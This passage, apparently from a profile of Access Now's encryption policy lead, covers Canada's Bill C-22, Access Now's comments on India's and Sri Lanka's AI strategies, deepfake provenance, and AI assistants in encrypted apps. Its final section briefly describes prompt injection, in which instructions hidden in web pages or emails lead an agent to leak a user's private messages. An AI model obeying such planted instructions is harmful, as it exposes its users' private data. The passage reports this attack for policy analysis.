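On 14 September 2026, in an open letter listed on Maheshwari's page, Access Now and other European civil society organisations asked the European Commission and members of the European Parliament to press Canada before the Senate finished its work. They wanted Canada to remove the duty to build surveillance capabilities and the blanket retention of data.

The Canadian government denies that the bill requires backdoors. According to its briefing notes, as summarised in *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a company may decline any requirement that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability". How much this protects encryption depends on the definition of that phrase, which became one of the main disputes in the Senate.

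A Senate committee adopted 11 amendments in November. Geist (2026), a law professor critical of the bill, welcomed two of them in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. One broadened the definition of systemic vulnerability but still left out risks that affect only people under a warrant. The other required the government to be satisfied that each obligation it imposed was necessary and proportionate. The committee refused to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect. Public safety department officials had told senators that such a limit would undermine a key goal of the law. They gave the signals between phones and cell towers as an example of data they wanted companies to keep.

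On 3 December, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment so that the part of the bill on companies' capabilities could never compel them to decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. Senators rejected it 49 to 13. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reports that Senator Tony Dean, who opposed the amendment, argued both that it would erode powers police needed and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. When a colleague objected that it could not be both, Dean replied that he believed it could.

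The Senate passed the bill the same day by 58 votes to 6, without either of the changes Access Now and its partners had sought. It then went back to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's amendments. The government supports eight of the 11 but opposes the requirement that obligations be necessary and proportionate.

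## What has she done on AI policy?

Maheshwari and two colleagues signed two submissions on AI, to India and Sri Lanka. Her Access Now staff page also lists two web posts that discuss AI, but neither has a byline. None of her known job titles mentions AI. She works on it as part of her other duties, when a government in her region asks for comments on an AI plan or when AI affects private messaging.

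### The submission on India's AI report

In November 2023, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up a subcommittee to recommend how the country should govern AI. The ministry published the subcommittee's draft report for comment on 6 January 2025. According to a response by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, the subcommittee recommended a body to coordinate AI policy across ministries, with a technical secretariat to advise it. The secretariat would keep a database of problems that AI systems had caused in practice and persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency.

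The subcommittee also favoured "techno-legal" measures, which build legal requirements into the technology itself. For deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI, it suggested, for example, giving the people and companies involved unique, unalterable identifiers and using watermarks to track the content, according to *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025).

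The consultation closed on 27 February 2025, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. Maheshwari's staff page at Access Now dates the organisation's comments 11 March, which is probably when it published them. She signed as Senior Policy Counsel and Encryption Policy Lead, alongside Shruti Narayan, Access Now's Asia Pacific policy counsel, and Raman Jit Singh Chima, its policy director for the region. The signatures don't show who drafted which part, though the passage on encryption falls within her field.

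In the four-page submission, Access Now supported the subcommittee's principles, including its emphasis on preventing harm, but wanted AI governance to strengthen people's rights as well. It warned that even a very large training dataset may not be diverse enough to produce balanced results, and that people may not have meaningfully consented to the use of their personal information in it. It asked for developers to disclose what kinds of data they had trained a model on.

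It also asked the government to make disclosure about AI mandatory "for government actors as well". The phrase "as well" could mean that companies should face the same duty, but later in the submission Access Now accepted that industry commitments would be voluntary. It therefore probably wanted a binding rule for the state and was prepared to accept voluntary commitments from companies. It asked the government to make industry groups consult widely when writing these commitments, and to urge companies to set up ways for security researchers to report flaws. It also wanted the commitments to give explicit priority to users' autonomy and privacy.

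Access Now also asked for a way for users and researchers to report errors in AI systems, and for developers to assess the environmental effects of AI and its data centres. It wanted the new coordinating committee to hear from academics and civil society as well as officials and companies, and it wanted the public to know about the incident database, comment on it and scrutinise it. The Centre for Internet & Society agreed that the database should be open to outside groups, but objected that it records harm after it has happened, so it can't replace an assessment of the risks before an agency starts using a system.

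### Deepfakes on encrypted platforms

The submission's only firm objection was to traceability, which the subcommittee had given as an example of a technical measure against deepfakes. Access Now asked the ministry not to consider it for end-to-end encrypted platforms. It argued that giving each user an identifier and tracking chains of messages would force these services to change their basic design and leave them unable to offer the privacy people use them for.

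Maheshwari and others had already made this argument against India's "first originator" rule. Tracing is also a poor way to find who made a deepfake, because it leads only to the first person who sent the file on that app.

The first of two main alternatives Access Now proposed was better reporting by users. The recipient's phone has already decrypted the message, so the recipient can send the platform a readable copy and identify the sender's account without weakening anyone else's encryption. The platform can then suspend the account or pass the material to the police. Reporting works well when a deepfake reaches its victim or someone who objects to it, but badly in a private group whose members all enjoy the material. It also always happens after at least one person has seen the fake.

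The second alternative was content provenance, a way of recording where a file came from. Under the best-known standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a camera or AI tool attaches a record of how it made the file and adds a digital signature using a secret key. Other software can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed the file since. A messaging app could run this check on the recipient's phone, after decryption, so the company wouldn't need to see the file.

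But the record is easy to lose. NTIA, a US government agency for telecoms policy, says a signature does not change the content, so people can copy the content without it. Someone making a malicious deepfake can also choose a tool that adds no record. A missing record therefore doesn't show whether a file is authentic, although NTIA warns that people may start to distrust any file that lacks one. Watermarks are harder to remove because the AI tool embeds them in the image or sound, but the tool's maker still has to add them.

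Access Now said provenance lets users verify the "veracity" of a file, which overstates what it can do. A valid signature shows a file's origin, but a genuine video can still have a false caption. A label also does little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude image of her, since they may already know it is fake. Provenance is more useful against political forgeries, where the harm depends on people believing them.

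### What the final Guidelines kept

In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to review the public comments and write the final framework. The ministry released the framework, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), in November. Several of the guidelines' recommendations overlap with Access Now's but are usually weaker.

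| Access Now's request | The November 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Advance rights as well as prevent harm | Give economic growth, inclusion, resilience and competitiveness as the primary goal; include "People First" among seven principles |
| Diverse training data and meaningful consent | Encourage representative local datasets; leave open how data protection exemptions apply to AI training |
| Mandatory disclosure by government | Ask developers and deployers to publish transparency reports; set no specific duty for government |
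| Channels for reporting errors | Recommend accessible complaint systems, in several languages, at organisations that deploy AI |
| Environmental assessments | Encourage smaller, more efficient models; require no assessment |
| Wider consultation | Propose a governance group of officials and regulators, with a separate expert committee to advise it |
| Public engagement with the incident database | Let individuals report incidents; make no promise that the public can read the entries |

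The government had received more than 2,500 submissions, and the committee did not say which ones had changed its mind. Other groups, including the Centre for Internet & Society, had made some of the same points, so the overlap is weak evidence that Access Now influenced the text.

The Guidelines did change the definition of traceability to a less threatening one: tracing a piece of content to its origin, such as a particular AI model. The committee acknowledged that such tools could threaten privacy and that malicious users could get around them, and it did not repeat the idea of an identifier for every user. But it did not exempt encrypted platforms, and Access Now did not get the assurance it had asked for. The committee left the choice of technical and legal measures against deepfakes to later expert bodies.

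The committee also listed loss of control over AI systems as a risk and recommended human oversight at critical points. Maheshwari is not known to have written or signed any text that discusses this subject.

### Voluntary measures or a new law

The committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws covered many of the risks. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code, and a company that trains a model on personal data without consent is accountable under the data protection law. The committee preferred targeted amendments to fill the remaining gaps.

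For the rest, it relied on voluntary codes and standards, which companies can revise quickly as risks change and which spare a young industry the cost of heavy regulation. Regulators could also see what worked before making it compulsory. The committee didn't expect goodwill to be enough, so it suggested rewarding companies with public certification and access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal immunity. It also said that some voluntary measures might later become mandatory.

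In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* (2025), Malhotra, a researcher at the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, called this a bet on self-regulation. She thought India's record gave little reason for confidence, citing corruption at the former Medical Council of India. She also cited a 2024 assessment of AI companies' voluntary pledges to the White House, which found that the companies had done more security testing and watermarking but had largely failed on consumer protection and on the use of personal data without consent. Customers can punish a bad company only if they can switch to another, and a study by India's competition regulator had found a few large firms dominating several levels of the AI market.

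Not all of her evidence supports new legislation. One of her cases is a student who died by suicide after allegedly being blackmailed with deepfake images. Blackmail was already a crime, so the case points more to problems with enforcement and prevention than to a gap in the law. Her argument about incident reporting is stronger. The committee wanted organisations to report AI incidents without fear of penalties, which should encourage honesty, but a company worried about its reputation can still keep quiet. Malhotra wanted reporting to be mandatory and the reports to be public. India already requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents, so there is a precedent for mandatory reporting.

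The government has since moved towards regulation. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from the Press Information Bureau, describes a 2026 amendment to the IT Rules that covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content and sets faster deadlines for removing it. MeitY has also created the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy between ministries, according to Digital India's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. In July 2026 the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules" for AI. He said even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now restricting access to some advanced models, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

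By October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw was saying that AI's risks warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper within 30 days, and Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that he expected industry to play a key role in regulation. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the paper was late and that the ministry blamed developments in advanced models.

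Government bodies have continued some work on AI without a general law. The telecom regulator published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecoms on 30 October, according to Rai's *TRAI & AI* (2026). *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that MeitY launched a handbook the next day on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy. The handbook builds on an Indian system in which software records a person's permission as a "consent token" before their data is shared. This is directly relevant to Access Now's concern about consent. But Ravindran's committee had warned that such privacy tools can make models perform worse and do little to control how anyone uses a model after training.

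Access Now has asked for binding rules on government use of AI. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) similarly argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Access Now's request may be considered again when the paper appears.

### Sri Lanka's AI strategy

The same three people signed a submission dated 6 January 2025 on Sri Lanka's draft national AI strategy. It is longer and much more demanding than the Indian one. The draft referred to "rapid acceleration" and to showing quick results in areas such as healthcare, education and public services. Access Now (2025) replied that mistakes did the most damage in these areas.

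Its main example came from the Netherlands, where the government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The system treated foreign-sounding names and dual nationality as signs of fraud. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered them to repay money. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

To prevent similar failures, Access Now proposed a public register of every AI or automated decision-making system the government was developing, testing or using. Each entry would give the system's purpose, the people it affected, the data it used and the official to contact about errors. Access Now also pointed out a weakness in Sri Lanka's data protection law, which lets people request a review only of decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official approves whatever the computer recommends, the decision arguably falls outside the rule.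 Access Now wanted a right to an explanation that covered these cases too.

Unlike the Indian submission, it also asked for outright bans on autonomous lethal weapons, indiscriminate biometric surveillance, and the use of AI to infer traits such as ethnicity or disability. Some of the wording is very broad. A ban on military AI "in any decision which may affect human life" could cover software that helps army doctors decide which casualties to treat first. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Digital Economy later invited further comments on the draft until 14 March 2025.

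### AI and encrypted messages

In September 2024, Access Now published answers to common questions about encryption, including whether platforms could use AI to scan encrypted messages without harming privacy. Access Now said they could not, mainly because scanning exposes what encryption is meant to keep private, whether a person or a machine does it. It also said that AI systems depend on collecting large amounts of personal data. This second reason is weaker because a company could train a scanner on other data and run it on a phone without collecting the owner's messages.

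The second post, Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity*, appeared on 5 February 2026 and is about the confidentiality of what people tell AI tools. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, republished it in March and credited only Access Now. The post was the first of a planned three-part series, and Maheshwari's staff page does not list the other two parts.

One of its examples is the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could reach a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories and secret keys. An intruder could have read the conversations without breaking any encryption. If a messaging company made the same mistake with end-to-end encrypted chats, the intruder would find only scrambled text.

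An AI assistant inside an encrypted app can remove the protection that encryption provides. Meta added its assistant to WhatsApp in April 2024. According to Access Now, if one person in a chat asks Meta AI to summarise it, the assistant can read the other person's messages without their consent, and the summary passes through Meta's servers. The DeepSeek case shows what can go wrong once any company holds conversations in readable form, though it doesn't show that Meta's servers are insecure.

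Access Now concedes that WhatsApp users always had to trust each other, since anyone in a chat could take a screenshot. Users can block these summaries, but they have to turn on the setting separately for every chat. Most people probably won't, so the default matters more than having that choice.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could expose more. An agent with full access to a phone can read messages after the app decrypts them. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or email, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent may follow them and send the attacker private information. Access Now pointed to two encrypted assistants, Maple and Confer, and did not conclude that AI assistants are incompatible with encryption. Confer comes from Moxie Marlinspike, who helped write Signal's encryption protocol.
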